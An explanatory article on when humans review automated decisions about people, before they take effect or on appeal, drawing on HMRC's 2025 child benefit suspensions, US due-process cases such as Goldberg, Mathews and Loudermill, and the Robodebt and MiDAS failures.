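# Human Review of AI Decisions, Before They Take Effect or on Appeal

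## Automated decisions about people and the points where a human can step in

Automated decision-making means using software to reach a decision about a person, or to help a human reach one. Welfare agencies use it to check who should keep a benefit, employers to sift applicants, banks to approve loans, and insurers to decide which treatments to pay for. The software can be a machine-learning model or a short list of fixed rules. Most organisations that use it leave some room for human judgement. In real-time review, a human examines an individual decision before it takes effect. In retrospective review, a human examines the decision after it has taken effect and can change it. An appeal is a retrospective review requested by the affected person or someone acting for them.

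When an agency's software flags a benefit claimant for suspected fraud, the claimant's payment may stop. Something very similar happened in the United Kingdom in 2025, when HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, which also pays child benefit, used airline passenger records to look for parents who had moved abroad and kept claiming. Between August and October it opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended the payment in every one, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), later told a parliamentary committee that, by late July 2026, about 14,400 claimants had been found eligible and about 9,300, or 39%, ineligible. Some of the 14,400 may have been cleared only because HMRC began accepting a phone call in place of documents once problems emerged. Even so, HMRC stopped payments to a great many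 families who were entitled to them.

### From data to effect

Suppose one of those claimants is a parent in Belfast who flew to Spain on holiday, landed in Dublin on the way back and drove home across the border. The 2025 exercise used only flight records, so a return by ferry, train or road left no trace, and the parent appears to have left and never come back. A cancelled trip can also look like a departure, because airlines send passenger details to the Home office, the interior ministry, before people travel. Marks reports that 744 of the 826 people in Northern Ireland who received an enquiry, about nine in ten, turned out to be eligible. A human can act at this stage by correcting the source data. HMRC has since added sea and rail crossings and excluded Northern Ireland claimants who travel to Ireland. Such corrections help everyone in the data, but at this stage nobody has reviewed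 the parent's own file.

Many systems next turn the data into a score. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British working-age benefits, has a machine-learning classifier for people who ask for an advance on their first payment of Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit. The DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes it as a tool for assessing risk before payment. The model was trained on past fraudulent claims and gives each claimant a risk score. Staff then review the claims that score above a threshold, according to an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*.

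HMRC used a cruder threshold, an apparent absence of twelve weeks or more. Someone has to choose such a threshold, and the choice largely determines how many innocent people are flagged. The search criteria are also easy to lose track of. HMRC's 2024 pilot searched the previous twelve months for absences, but the 2025 search went back five years. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants who matched had stayed about the same.

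A human could first examine this one parent's case at the decision itself. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, says oversight can matter most at this stage because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. In the pilot, experienced HMRC staff searched the payroll tax system for signs that the claimant still had a job in the UK. That check removed 12% of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone or stopped any payments. A Belfast parent on a local payroll would probably never have known they had been flagged.

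For the 2025 rollout, the experienced staff were not available in time. HMRC thought the payroll check was too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them, so it moved the check to the end of the process. When HMRC brought back a simplified version that autumn, using information that had been in its own systems throughout, it restored 5,327 payments by mid-November, 22% of those it had suspended. But the check does not cover the self-employed, and even in the pilot, when staff ran it before suspending payments, HMRC found only 61% of the claimants whose payments it suspended to be ineligible.

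In 2025, HMRC suspended the payment at the same time as it sent the claimant a letter, which gave her a month to reply. Anyone whose trip had been to a country in the European Economic Area, including Spain, received 14 pages with more than 70 questions. Since March 2026, HMRC has sent the letter first and given claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it suspends payment. This adds another point where people can step in, because the claimant can supply the missing fact with a school letter or bank statement, and an official can read it while she is still being paid.

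The remaining chances for a person to step in all come after the payment has stopped. Staff read the evidence the claimant sends and either restore the payment or end the claim. A claimant who loses can ask for a "mandatory reconsideration", in which HMRC looks at its own decision again, and can appeal after that. HMRC had finished with the cases of 76% of eligible claimants by mid-November 2025 and 93% by the end of December, and it backdated their payments.

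HMRC had already stopped the payments when its staff read the evidence, but they read it before ending anyone's entitlement, so on one description a human looked first. *Is That Your Final Decision?*, a paper on European data protection law, identifies this as a general difficulty with multi-stage processes, where it is often unclear which stage contains "the decision". It is easier to say when a household is affected, since the loss begins on the day the payment fails to arrive.

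### Software that decides and software that advises

HMRC told the auditors that it had not used any automated decision-making. It said its staff had made each suspension by hand, working from guidance, which would mean the software only advised them.

Software decides when its output takes effect without a person's involvement, and advises when a person weighs the output with other information before deciding. South Africa's social security agency relied on an automated vetting system to identify who was eligible for a relief grant that began in 2020, which is close to letting software decide. The High Court found the system unconstitutional and invalid, and the government has appealed, according to the legal scholar Mark Gaffley in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

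Agencies more often describe their software as advisory. Over three years, DWP staff rejected around 7,000 requests for advances that a model had identified as high-risk, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. The department is now testing another model to pick existing Universal Credit claims for review, and again says that staff will make all the decisions (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026). Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have bought AI tools that flag problems in food-aid cases, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. New Zealand's accident insurer, ACC, trained a model to find injured people whose weekly compensation it could suspend quickly. *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants* (Bradley, 2026) reports that staff had reviewed 2,117 flagged claims since June and that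 suspensions had risen sharply.

Software described as advisory can still harm people before anyone acts on its advice. The BBC's *Universal Credit* reported in 2023 that DWP put payments on hold for claimants whom its model scored as risky, until an official had dealt with the referral. Universal Credit advances are meant for people in urgent need, so the delay itself harms them. A Dutch court faced the same problem in a case about SyRI, a government system that searched linked records for signs of welfare fraud and produced risk reports on individuals. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains that the court held that submitting such a report had no legal effect on the person but did affect them significantly. The court left open whether the report was an automated decision in the legal sense.

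A person can also take part in a decision without really reviewing it. The EDPS points out that the process is in effect automatic if an official accepts the output mainly because a computer produced it. In one of its examples, police officers in Durham, in northern England, had the final say on how to deal with suspects but frequently followed a risk tool's recommendation. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) gives the example of an official who must click "approve" on every case before anything can happen, even though the click provides no oversight.

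For this reason lawyers look beyond whether a person took part. A decision is solely automated, in the sense that now matters most, when it has no meaningful human involvement. Involvement is meaningful when the person has the authority, information and time to reach a different result. HMRC's suspensions look doubtful by that measure. The staff had authority, because they could decline to suspend. Whether they had enough time is harder to judge from outside, though HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries in the busiest week. The process was plainly weak on information. Even if HMRC's statement that humans made the suspensions is accurate, the Belfast parent could still lose her payment without anyone opening the payroll record that would have cleared her.

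### Three forms of a right to a human decision

Many governments have responded to systems like these by endorsing a "right to human decision". *The right to human decision*, a paper listed by the International Conference on Machine Learning, counts the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among them. Their guidelines would make important AI decisions subject to review by humans with final authority. This wording does not specify when the review happens, so a human could step in before the payment stops or months later. The paper separates three things the right might mean, which differ in when the human steps in.

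A right to contest lets a person take a machine's decision to a human reviewer. This normally means retrospective review, because there has to be a decision before anyone can dispute it. The Belfast parent loses the payment, then objects, and a human reviews the decision. The review comes before the harm only if the agency gives notice in advance or holds the decision back while she objects.

A right to opt out lets a person choose to have a human make the decision instead of software, provided they opt out before the decision takes effect. This works for loan and job applications, because the applicant can state a preference when applying. It works poorly for fraud detection, because people may not know they are being checked, as the parent did not know that anyone was comparing her flights with her benefit record, and because many suspects would avoid detection if they could decline the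 check.

The remaining form excludes machines entirely from certain kinds of decision. A human decides every such case before the outcome takes effect, whether or not the person affected asks. The software produces no result to review, but the timing is the same as in real-time review. Canada has a milder version for its federal agencies. Software may assist, but a human must make the final decision at the two highest levels of impact, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

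All of this assumes that human decisions can be distinguished from machine decisions. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, complained that no jurisdiction had defined the right with any precision, and *The right to human decision* predicts that mixed human and AI decision-makers will blur the line further. In the HMRC case, for example, a law barring software from suspending child benefit would have changed nothing in 2025, because by HMRC's account software did not make any of the suspensions.

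### How often the rules rely on a human afterwards

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official papers from around the world and sorted them by the role they gave humans. This is the best count of what rulemakers had chosen, but it is now some years old.

| Approach | Documents | Laws and bills | Official guidance | Papers on US risk-assessment tools |
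|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 23 | 8 | 10 |

The policies that restrict solely automated decisions are the ones that provide for human intervention after the decision. Green writes that twelve of the nineteen policies in this group give people an explicit right to ask a human to review a decision made by software and consider changing it. Elsewhere he counts twenty policies in the group and names seven exceptions, so the figure could be thirteen. Either figure is roughly three-fifths of the group and more than half of all the legislation he found. The documents that stress discretion or meaningful input mostly involve the human at the moment of decision. Green thought that people perform poorly in both positions.

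Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the model for many of these laws, human review after a decision largely substitutes for human involvement before it. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for consent, contracts and decisions that a law authorises, but an agency or company relying on an exception must provide safeguards, which may include human intervention. The article does not apply if a human is meaningfully involved from the start. Britain, whose 2018 statute is in Green's survey, has since relied more on later review. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), UK law now permits most solely automated decisions by default, so long as people receive information about them and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

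Having a human review decisions before they take effect requires trained staff for every case, including the many that nobody would have disputed. HMRC dropped its payroll check because it did not have those staff. Relying on appeals instead leaves people who were entitled to their money without it until the appeal is decided. The law usually determines which decisions need prior review by two criteria, both reflected in Article 22: materiality, or how much the decision matters to the person, and substantiality, or how large a part the technology played in reaching it. The Belfast parent's case is hard to classify on both criteria because she lost £27.05 a week, at the current rate for a first child, and an official had formally made the decision.

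## What separates real-time review from retrospective review

A human review of the Belfast parent's case is real-time if it happens before her payment stops and retrospective if it happens afterwards. The time between the software's output and the review doesn't affect which kind it is.

Review is real-time here if it happens before the decision takes effect, even if it is slow. This differs a little from the ordinary sense of "real time", which suggests speed. Suppose an insurer's software marks claims for refusal all day, and the insurer sends nothing out until a clerk has gone through the batch the next morning. The clerk's review is real-time because no customer has lost anything yet. But if a bank's software blocks a card at a supermarket till and an employee looks at the case four minutes later, the review is retrospective because the customer has already gone home without the shopping.

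Kevin Baum and Johann Laux classify the overnight batch the same way in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. They call it "synchronous with latency" because a person can intervene before the individual output takes effect. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, draws almost the same line. Its draft guidance from March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, says human involvement must come before an organisation applies a decision to a person, and while it can still change that decision. Someone who sees the file in time but cannot stop anything therefore does not count as human involvement. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

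Decisions can be reviewed on a large scale before they take effect. US law requires federal reviewers to examine at least half of state agencies' disability benefit approvals before they take effect. The Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* covers 358,000 such reviews in the 2024 fiscal year, at a direct cost of about $60 million, or roughly $170 each. Reviewers sent back about 14,700 cases, and the agency expected about 5,700 decisions to change. These reviews cover only decisions in the claimant's favour, so they mainly protect public money. Claimants whose approvals are reversed can still appeal, and the agency estimates that only about 3,200 of the 5,700 reversals will stand after appeals. The same case can therefore be reviewed both before the decision takes effect and on appeal, often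 with different results.

The American example is also evidence against the EDPS's description of sampling, where staff check only a subset of decisions, as "inherently retrospective". Most quality checking is retrospective, but an agency can also take its subset out of the queue and check it before anyone is paid or refused. In that case, only the people in the subset get real-time review.

### A required approval and a chance to veto

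An organisation can involve a human before decisions take effect by requiring someone to approve each one, or by giving someone a limited time to veto it. Baum and Laux compare the required approval to a gate and the veto to a switch. With a gate, the process produces no decision unless the human contributes. They call this role constitutive and use the common phrase "human in the loop" only for it. With a switch, the process produces a decision by default, and a human "on the loop" can prevent or change it. They call this role corrective.

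The influential engineering scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 puts these arrangements one step apart. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a restricted time to veto before the computer acts. Baum and Laux think the scale treats a change in kind as one more increment. The change is easy to miss while reviewers are doing their job, because an alert reviewer can stop a bad decision at either level. It becomes obvious when a backlog builds up and nobody responds, because the computer then acts at level 6 but not at level 5.

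| If no human acts | Someone already receiving a benefit | Someone applying for one |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse decisions need approval | Payment continues | Application stays undecided, with no payment |
| Adverse decisions allow time for a veto | Payment stops when the time runs out | Refusal goes out when the time runs out |

Required approval is safer for people who already have the benefit, but it is less clear that it is safer for applicants. An applicant in an unread queue has no money and may not even have a refusal to appeal against. *AllotNet* (2026) describes a model for allocating humanitarian aid that may put households in a queue for human review, but "it may not reject anyone on its own". This rule protects households from refusal by a machine, but not from waiting. The paper describes the human as someone who vetoes, though by Baum and Laux's definitions the human is a gate,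 because no rejection can happen without one.

A mandatory sign-off remains a gate even if the official signs everything. A supervisor with a veto may study a case carefully and not intervene. The review then has no causal effect on the result, but Baum and Laux think it still matters, because the supervisor would have stopped a defective decision. They argue that human oversight, in the sense the EU's AI Act requires, is always a corrective role, because someone whose action the process needs in every case is part of the process and badly placed to supervise it. One person can hold both roles, but they expect this to create conflicts and suggest adding an independent overseer elsewhere in the organisation.

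Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, count anyone who can intervene in an individual decision as "in" the loop, including many people whom Baum and Laux would put "on" it. They add that their definition arguably covers a system that lets people obtain immediate human review before the organisation implements the decision. They chose this definition because lawmakers tend to think about the individual decision, but they also call it misleading because it hides the people who design the system and select its data. Their broad grouping is more useful for judging whether human review comes in time, since approvals and vetoes both happen before a decision takes effect. The difference between approvals and vetoes matters more to a manager who wants to know what will happen when half the reviewers are on leave.

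### Where an appeal fits

Baum and Laux divide the corrective role into three modes. In the synchronous mode, a human watches the system run and can intervene in the current case. In the asynchronous mode, a human periodically reviews logs or audits and changes how the system behaves in future, for example by adjusting a parameter. In the anticipatory mode, a human sets limits in advance on what the system may do and revises them with experience. HMRC's exclusion of Northern Ireland claimants who travel to Ireland is one such limit.

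Required approval and synchronous correction are both forms of real-time review. Baum and Laux do not discuss appeals, and none of their three modes describes one. They state that asynchronous correction changes the process, not the individual decision already made. The officer who restores the Belfast parent's payment also acts after the fact, but changes one past decision and leaves the system as it was.

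Their scheme can still cover an appeal, because the classification depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. In their example, a car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route, so the same driver is in the loop for lanes and on the loop for routes. One can treat the parent's appeal as a separate process that produces a new decision. The appeal officer is then a gate, since no appeal decision comes out without the officer. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a companion to its other draft, fits this reading, because it calls for human reviewers to assess any reconsideration before the organisation applies it.

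One can also treat the original decision and the appeal as a single long process that ends in a final answer. The officer then corrects a default outcome, and does so in time if the payment has continued during the appeal, much like the clerk with the overnight batch. But if the payment stopped months ago, the description fails Baum and Laux's own test, because the output took effect before anyone could intervene.

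The scheme can therefore include appeals, but it obscures a difference in timing. The appeal officer is accurately called a gate, but so is an official who approves a suspension beforehand, and the shared label doesn't show that the family making the appeal has already gone months without the money. A classification meant to protect the family has to record when the effect began as well as what the human contributed.

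The asynchronous mode describes an audit well. Auditors examine many past decisions to correct the system, and they need not reopen anyone's case. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study in which eight university tutors reviewed anonymised conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant. The researchers used the tutors' feedback once, to revise the assistant's instructions. A tutor who found a misleading answer could therefore help later students but had no direct way to reach the student who had read it, and several tutors complained that they could not tell whether their work did any good. In week nine the researchers added a feature for messaging the student concerned. The stakes were low and there was no decision to reverse, but audits ordinarily have the same limit, since they can improve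 later decisions without helping the people already affected.

The same limit appears in a hiring example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), where transcription software may make more errors with some applicants than with others. The person overseeing in real time can ignore the AI's evaluation and judge the applicant independently. Staff who oversee the system as a whole can issue a warning or stop the evaluation module, and compliance staff can also suggest ways to fix unfairness. None of the interventions listed for these two groups reopens the application of someone the firm has already rejected. Such aggregate oversight scales well but "sees individual harm late", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it. The EDPS warns that if auditors work from a sample, errors outside it may go unnoticed, and the people affected have no immediate way to seek redress.

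The ICO separates "human involvement", which happens while an organisation is reaching a decision, from "human intervention", which the affected person has a legal right to request afterwards. Spot checks satisfy neither requirement, because they leave some decisions unexamined and the affected person does not request them.

Appeals and audits also draw on different evidence. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) includes wrong information about the person and neglected relevant facts among the grounds for reversing a decision. The Belfast parent can show both with a school letter confirming that her children never left. An auditor does not have that letter but can see that most of the Northern Ireland enquiries concerned eligible people, which no single claimant could see. Appeals can also provide evidence for an audit. The ICO advises organisations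 to track how often reviewers change decisions on request, because frequent changes may point to a fault in the system.

Retrospective review can begin without a request. HMRC's simplified payroll check in autumn 2025 was more than an audit because it restored particular families' payments, but it was not an appeal because no family had to request it.

### When the effect begins

The test depends on when a decision takes effect, and organisations have some freedom in how they describe this. The timing is open to dispute in four situations.

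Suspending a payment during an investigation affects the claimant from the first missed payment, as it did for HMRC's claimants, even if the agency says it has decided nothing yet. The ICO reasons similarly that when software freezes a bank account over possible fraud, the freeze can be a significant decision because of its effect on the person's finances, whatever the bank concludes later. It helps to count the suspension and the end of entitlement as separate decisions, because an HMRC official who reads the claimant's documents in the fifth week can still prevent a wrong termination but not a wrong suspension. Companies have reason to take such classifications seriously, given the €825 million fine on Uber, which *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects with the EU's restrictions on automated decisions.

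When a decision is announced 30 days ahead, it normally takes effect when the notice runs out, so a human who reviews the case before then is doing so in real time. HMRC's current practice of writing first and suspending a month later works this way. But the notice only makes such a review possible. The ICO's draft gives organisations a month to answer a challenge to an automated decision, and up to two more if the request is complex. A claimant who objects on day 20 could get an answer on day 50, within the ICO's limit but nearly three weeks after the payment stopped, unless the organisation holds the decision until it has replied.

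A notice period doesn't ensure human review if staff read only the objections. A claimant who never opens the letter would lose the payment without anyone having considered the case. The ICO gives the example of a bank that sets credit limits automatically and has a human look at a case only if the customer challenges the result. It concludes that this process lacks meaningful human involvement. By the same reasoning, claimants who don't object during a notice period would receive a solely automated decision.

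Some decisions also affect people as soon as the notification letter arrives. A tenant who learns that housing support will end next month may give up the flat this week. Reviewing the decision before the letter goes out therefore helps that tenant more than reviewing it during the notice period.

A stay keeps a decision from taking effect while an appeal is pending. If the stay applies automatically from the day of the decision, the decision takes effect only when the appeal fails or the deadline for appealing passes. Anyone who appeals therefore gets a human review before losing anything, which makes this real-time review in its timing, even though it is called an appeal. If someone misses the deadline, the decision takes effect without human review.

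If a tribunal grants a stay after payments have stopped, the review remains retrospective, because the decision took effect the day they stopped. The stay can still limit interim harm, the loss a person suffers between a wrong decision taking effect and its correction. But while an appeal continues, a stay usually does not help applicants who never had the benefit, because suspending a refusal does not start payments. They would need a provisional payment, which is a bigger demand on an agency than leaving an existing payment in place.

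The two kinds of review are hardest to tell apart when several firms reuse the same score. Suppose a credit agency scores someone in January, a bank refuses that person a loan in March because of the score, and a phone company refuses them a contract in June. Each refusal takes effect when the firm acts on it, so a phone company employee who examines the application before that firm's refusal is doing real-time review of the contract decision. The employee can do nothing about the loan and probably cannot change the score.

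The score may also be a decision in its own right. The ICO gives "decision" a broad meaning, including conclusions that may influence later actions, and the EU's Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case, as Baum and Laux note, that producing a credit score can be an automated decision. If the score is a decision, it is best treated as taking effect when a firm first relies on it, which here means March. Before then, a human at the credit agency could have corrected it in time. A later correction would still protect the person when the next firm uses the score, but it would come too late for the loan.

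That date may be hard for the person to discover, since a firm can use a score to decide who gets an offer, and people rarely know about offers they did not get. Under the ICO's draft, a firm that makes an automated decision about someone should disclose whether another organisation's data influenced the result. A refused customer would then at least know that they could complain to others besides the phone company.

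## The argument for a human check before a decision takes effect

The case for real-time review rests on what happens to people between a wrong decision and its correction. In premises, it runs like this:

1. Some wrong decisions do harm that a later reversal cannot repair.
2. The person affected often cannot bear the loss while waiting for the reversal.
3. A human check beforehand would prevent enough of these wrong decisions.
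4. So the human check must come before the decision takes effect.

The first two premises can apply to different people. If a letting agent's software wrongly rejects a tenant who has savings, she can support herself during an appeal, but the flat goes to someone else in the meantime, and winning won't get it back. A claimant with no savings whose benefit stops may eventually recover every pound but run out of food first. The two problems often occur together, because a missed payment can lead to an eviction that back pay does not reverse.

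The first premise is only that some wrong decisions do lasting harm, so it holds even though many administrative decisions concern money, which an agency can pay back, as HMRC did when it backdated child benefit. But anyone relying on the premise has to say which decisions they mean. They also have to count the harm on both sides because, as Huq notes, mistakes in the other direction can be irreparable too. If a human overrules a bail tool that had correctly flagged a defendant as dangerous, the defendant may commit a violent crime.

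One objection to the second premise is that many people have savings, relatives or other benefits to fall back on, and that an agency can hear appeals quickly or make provisional payments during the wait. How much this helps depends on whether people have this other support and whether appeals are quick in practice.

The third premise is appealing largely because of cases like that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whom Huq discusses. She lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and no one discovered the mistake until one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq objects that reviewers also introduce new mistakes, and that in many studies human overrides made a statistical tool's predictions worse.

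Someone can accept all three premises and still dispute the conclusion. Checking every case costs money and keeps other people waiting, and the same staff might do more good by correcting the data. An agency could also delay its decision only for those who object. The argument therefore needs a way to weigh the harm a check prevents against the money and time it takes. American courts developed one for decisions by human officials decades ago.

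### Why welfare could not stop before a hearing

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's property without "due process of law". In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court treated welfare payments as something close to property and held that New York could not end them until the recipient had a hearing.

New York City already had at least two officials consider a case before it stopped someone's payments, and a third if the recipient asked. A caseworker who doubted someone's eligibility first had to discuss those doubts with the recipient. If the caseworker still thought the person ineligible, a supervisor had to agree. The city then sent a letter with its reasons, and the recipient had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file and to send that official a written statement. Payments continued until this process was over.

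The review in *Goldberg* happened before welfare benefits were cut off, but the Court found it inadequate because recipients could not appear before the official who made the final decision. Many could not write well enough to argue their case on paper, and a written statement could not adapt to the official's concerns. They also could not safely rely on the caseworker to present their case, because the caseworker had usually gathered the evidence against them. The Court required an impartial official and a chance for recipients to speak and to question the witnesses against them. *Goldberg* is therefore mainly authority for a hearing, which is a different safeguard from a human check.

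The Court's reasoning on timing closely follows the first two premises. Stopping welfare during a dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". It also makes the appeal harder to win, because someone looking for food and rent has less time and energy to fight a welfare office. New York offered a full hearing after payments stopped, and its rules allowed ten working days to hold one and twelve more to decide, but the state conceded that it did not keep to these limits.

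The state's main objection was cost. Most people do not contest the end of their benefits, so the state would hold fewer hearings if it held them only afterwards. If hearings came first, ineligible recipients would spend money in the meantime that the state could never recover. The Court accepted that some money would be lost, but thought that prompt hearings and better use of staff would limit the amount. It required the official at the early hearing to make only an initial finding on whether the grounds for stopping payment were valid. A state could instead hold a single full hearing if it kept paying until then, which amounts to a stay.

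Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying people, some of them fraudsters, money it had never owed them. He also complained that the majority had simply weighed one interest against another, and that nobody could predict the result in the next case.

### Why disability benefits could

Six years later the Court weighed the interests again and reached the opposite result. Eldridge, a disabled worker, had received federal disability insurance since 1968. In 1972 the state agency that monitored his condition sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him it had tentatively concluded that he was no longer disabled. He replied in writing that the agency had mistaken his spinal arthritis for a strained back. The agency stopped his benefits anyway, and he sued for the kind of hearing that *Goldberg*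 had required.

Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote for a majority that refused it. His opinion set out three factors that American courts still use to decide what procedure the Constitution demands:

- the private interest that the official action affects
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of extra safeguards
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work the extra safeguards would take

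On the first factor, Powell stressed that disability insurance does not depend on financial need. A recipient might have savings, a working spouse or a private pension, and could claim welfare if the family fell below subsistence. He accepted that losing benefits could cause significant hardship, since most of these families had modest means and the wait for a decision after a hearing was more than a year from the time benefits stopped. He still thought this hardship was likely to be less than a welfare recipient's.

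The two cases differed more on the second factor. Welfare eligibility could depend on whether an official believed someone, whereas disability usually depended on medical evidence that doctors could present well in writing. Eldridge's representative could see the whole file, and the agency had told Eldridge what it thought and why before it acted. His supporters pointed out that many appeals succeeded. The share of decisions reversed ranged from 3.3% of all terminations to 58.6% of those that reached the later stage of appeal. Powell gave these figures limited weight because claimants could add new evidence throughout the process, and 30% to 40% of appealed cases had involved a fresh medical examination. A reversal therefore did not necessarily show that the first official had misread the evidence available at the time.

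As for the government's interest, Powell expected nearly everyone to ask for a hearing if benefits continued until it took place. He thought the cost might reduce the money available for deserving claimants, because welfare budgets are limited.

Justice William Brennan, who had written the *Goldberg* opinion, dissented. He called the majority's view that the loss would be limited "speculative". According to the oral argument, after the Eldridges' benefits stopped, a lender foreclosed on their home, creditors repossessed their furniture, and the couple and their children slept in one bed. Powell would answer that procedure has to suit most cases, and one family's experience doesn't establish what usually happens. But it does show that a family can depend on a benefit to keep its home even when the benefit isn't means-tested.

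Before Eldridge's benefits stopped, a physician and a trained evaluator had examined his case, a federal examiner had reviewed their conclusion, and Eldridge had seen the reasons and replied. In *Mathews*, the Court refused him only a further hearing in person. The decision did not go as far as permitting agencies to act first and review later, though it sometimes looks that way. An agency that let software end a benefit and kept its staff for appeals would be offering much less than Eldridge got.

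### A short check first and a full hearing later

The U.S. Supreme Court reached a compromise in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985). James Loudermill, a school security guard in Ohio, had said on his job application that he had no felony conviction. His employer later found one for grand larceny and dismissed him without asking him about it. At his appeal, he said he had believed the offence was a misdemeanour. The referee who heard him recommended giving him his job back, but the full commission upheld the dismissal about nine months after he had appealed.

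The Court held that an employee with a legal right to keep a job must have notice of the charges and a chance to respond before losing it. This step can be brief. It serves as "an initial check against mistaken decisions", and the employer needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the charges are true and justify dismissal. A fuller hearing can follow, and the Court did not consider a nine-month wait for one too long. The ruling mattered well beyond Cleveland because Ohio and 19 other states had laws that let public employees make their case only after dismissal (Education Week, 1985).

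The companion case is better evidence for the first premise. Richard Donnelly, a school bus mechanic, lost his job in 1977 after failing an eye examination. The appeal commission spent a year deciding whether he had appealed in time, then ordered his employer to take him back without back pay, so he lost more than a year's wages despite winning. People who say appeals put things right tend to assume the appeal body can and will restore everything, but that depends on its powers.

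### The three factors and the suspended child benefit

American constitutional law does not bind HMRC, but the *Mathews* factors are a useful way to think about the Belfast parent.

Her private interest is real but fairly modest. She lost £27.05 a week from a benefit that, like Eldridge's, does not depend on proof of need. Most of the eligible claimants waited months rather than more than a year. On this factor alone she is closer to Eldridge than to the families in *Goldberg*, although HMRC did not know which of its claimants could manage without the money.

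Her case is strong on the risk of error. Roughly six in ten of the people whose payments HMRC suspended turned out to be eligible. Even allowing for those whom HMRC cleared on lighter evidence, that is far higher than the 3.3% of terminations reversed overall in *Mathews*. Extra safeguards would have helped. The payroll check that HMRC brought back in the autumn restored 5,327 payments without requiring anything from the families, equal to more than a third of all the claimants HMRC eventually cleared.

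A month's notice means the government pays about £117 more to each one-child family that turns out to be ineligible. For the roughly 9,300 ineligible claimants, that comes to a little over £1 million before HMRC recovers any of it. There is also the cost of staff to read the replies, though HMRC would have needed them in any case.

Together, the factors support something like the *Loudermill* compromise, in which HMRC sends a letter, allows time to reply and has an official read the reply before it stops the money. They don't support a hearing in person, because documents can settle whether a child still lives in Belfast, and a school letter is better proof than testimony. But the concern in *Goldberg* about people who struggle to write still applies to HMRC's long questionnaire.

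The result would be less clear for someone applying for a Universal Credit advance. The applicant's need is probably more urgent than the parent's, but all three American cases involved people losing something they already had.

### What appeals repaired after Robodebt and MiDAS

In two larger failures, software acted first and the people affected had to object afterwards. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for past welfare overpayments. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job and claimed unemployment benefit for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging made it look as though they had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. The agency then claimed the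 benefit back unless the person could disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. Previously, staff had generally looked into such mismatches themselves before raising a debt.

*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), a chapter on automation in the legal system, attributes the errors to flawed data, false factual assumptions and mistakes about the law. In approving a class-action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. There is no error rate in the usual sense, because some of these people may have owed something and averaged income could not show whether they did.

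Appeals found the fault early. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging could not by itself prove a debt. The government did not challenge the ruling, but it kept using the method for everyone else until November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. It then repaid the money, and the 2021 settlement added A$112 million in compensation. This came too late for some people. A royal commission that reported in 2023 heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

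Robodebt strongly supports the first two premises but supports the third less clearly, because a prior check helps only if the person doing it is allowed to question the method. An official who rang the employer before raising a debt would have prevented many of the false claims, but one told to apply the averaging formula by hand would have produced the same debts as the software.

Michigan's unemployment benefits system, MiDAS, began checking for fraud in October 2013. It could label a claim fraudulent, demand the money back and add a penalty without an official's involvement. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* reports that the software labelled 40,195 claims fraudulent between 2013 and 2015, and that about 85% of those labels, roughly 34,000, were false. The agency's revenue from these cases rose from $3 million to $69 million. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age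 of AI* gives an error rate of 93% and says that people received bills for about five times their original benefits. The 93% rate covers the first batch of about 22,000 cases that the agency reviewed, while the 85% rate covers all the fully automated ones.

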